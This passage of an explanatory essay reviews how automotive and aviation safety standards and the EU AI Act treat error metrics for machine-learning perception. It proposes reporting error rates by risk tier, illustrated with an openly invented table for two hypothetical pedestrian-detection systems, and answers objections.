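The main standards for cars require developers to analyse hazards separately, but largely let them choose how to measure a network's errors. For acceptable safety, ISO 21448 requires the absence of unreasonable risk from "every hazard" associated with the intended function, including functions that use machine learning. The developer has to evaluate each hazard and specify what remaining risk is acceptable. A good average across all hazards would not meet this requirement, but the standard doesn't specify what share of pedestrians a network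 may miss. The 2022 edition remains current, though a new one was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals more directly with AI in vehicles. It has clauses on classifying errors by their effect on safety and on designing metrics and thresholds. But according to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says the specification recommends deriving a network's safety requirements from several sources, including the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses found in use. In February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

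ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL ratings. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this creates a gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network, but the two older standards don't provide a way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Song and colleagues also say that acceptance criteria for self-driving systems are not yet established. Developers can therefore follow all three standards and still have to set the network's acceptable error rates themselves.

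UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address. It does not set pass marks for performance. The developer has to choose indicators of safety, justify them and keep monitoring them once the product is in use. A separate error rate for each risk tier could be one of these indicators, but the standard doesn't prescribe it.

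The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025. In the guidance, the agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data cover them, and choose their own performance measures to fit the safety assessment. As with design assurance levels, applicants need stronger evidence where a failure could be more severe. The guidance has no standard list of risk tiers for types of misclassification.

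The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring results by slice. Providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the level and the measure in the instructions for use. Their technical documentation must give the accuracy overall and for specific groups of people. SMIRK's results for men, women and children would fit this format, but the format does not group results by risk, so a report could satisfy it without separating a pedestrian missed at 10 metres from one missed at 80.

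The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft covered by EU approval rules. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for those sectors, and it could use those rules to require a separate error rate for each risk tier.

### A tiered report for Systems A and B

A tiered report needs little more than the results a tester already has. The example below covers Systems A and B from the imaginary 10,000-image suite, and the numbers of breaks are also invented. The limits are still 3% for the high and low tiers and 5% for the middle tier. The upper bound is the highest true error rate that is plausible given the results, at 95% confidence, calculated with the exact one-sided formula.

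| System and tier | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Upper bound | Limit | Breaks since last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 14.2% | 3% | 0 |
| A, middle | 1,800 | 90 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5% | 6 |
| A, low | 8,000 | 90 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3% | 12 |
| **A, overall accuracy 98.0%** | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | | | 18 |
| B, high | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 3% | 2 |
| B, middle | 1,800 | 72 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5% | 11 |
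| B, low | 8,000 | 224 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3% | 30 |
| **B, overall accuracy 97.0%** | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% | | | 43 |

As before, the measured rates put System A over the high-tier limit and System B within all three limits. But if the upper bound must also be below the limit, System B fails in the high and low tiers, so neither system is ready.

If System B's high-tier error rate stayed at 2%, about 850 high-tier images would be enough to bring the upper bound below 3%. Its low-tier error rate of 2.8% is so close to the limit that showing the same would take roughly 20,000 images. Improving the network, or reconsidering whether the low-tier limit needs to be that strict, would probably be easier.

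The column for breaks matters when a developer replaces one version with another. Half of System B's high-tier errors are new, and they are worth inspecting individually because the previous safety case may have relied on the old version getting those cases right. Practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues asked how to reuse safety evidence across frequent updates, and rated the question 3.8 out of 5 for importance and urgency. A list of breaks by tier would at least show which parts of the old safety case need checking.

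### Objections to tiered reporting

Whoever sets the risk tiers can make the system look safer than it is. Merging System A's high and middle tiers, for example, would lower its worst error rate from 10% to 5.5% without any change to the network. AIST's small objects and SMIRK's two versions of the sequence limit show that a test can become easier even when nobody intends to mislead. To guard against this, the developer should publish the tiers and limits, with reasons, before the test. If it changes them later, it should score the old and new versions of the system under both schemes. Tiers fixed early can still be poorly chosen, so somebody other than the developer should review them, especially any situations that the developer proposes to leave out.

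Small tiers also give weak evidence, as System B's four errors in 200 images illustrate. Reporting only the overall accuracy wouldn't remove that uncertainty, because those 200 images would still be the only evidence about high-risk errors. The upper bound shows the uncertainty and lets the tester calculate how many more images to collect. Dividing the suite more finely increases the chance that at least one true error rate lies above its 95% bound. That chance is about 14% with three tiers, and with dozens of slices it becomes likely. A few tiers with strict limits, plus a larger number of slices that prompt further investigation, seem better than a strict limit on every slice.

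Developers may train on the images in a public test suite or keep adjusting the network until its score improves. Testers can publish the tier definitions and some examples but keep the scored images private, and have a separate team run the test, as the SMIRK project did. Even a private suite becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn something from each result. Suppose a developer submits ten versions that all have a true high-tier error rate of 3%, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one version makes no more than two errors in 200, an apparent rate of 1% or less, is 46%. Testers therefore need new high-tier images for the final decision, and these are the hardest to find.

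Focusing on the high tier may let small harms accumulate. With the more realistic traffic mix used earlier, System B had a slightly worse risk score than System A. In every 10,000 images, it made about 159 more low-tier errors, which outweighed its having about 5 fewer middle-tier errors and 0.8 fewer high-tier ones. This is a good reason not to report the high tier alone or let it decide everything. A limit on low-tier errors and a published total both guard against small harms accumulating. Developers should also check whether low-tier errors occur together, since ten needless slowdowns on one journey might lead a driver to switch the system off.

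The last objection is that one number is easier to compare. For a similar reason, Borg and colleagues chose among versions of SMIRK's detector by a single score, average precision at 50% overlap. They considered adding terms for fairness and other qualities, but preferred a measure that people could interpret. A single score is useful for that kind of routine choice, and a tiered report can still include it. Buyers and regulators can also calculate a risk score by applying their own weights to the table. They can't work out the errors in each tier from a single score, because a system with 98% accuracy could have no high-tier errors or 200.
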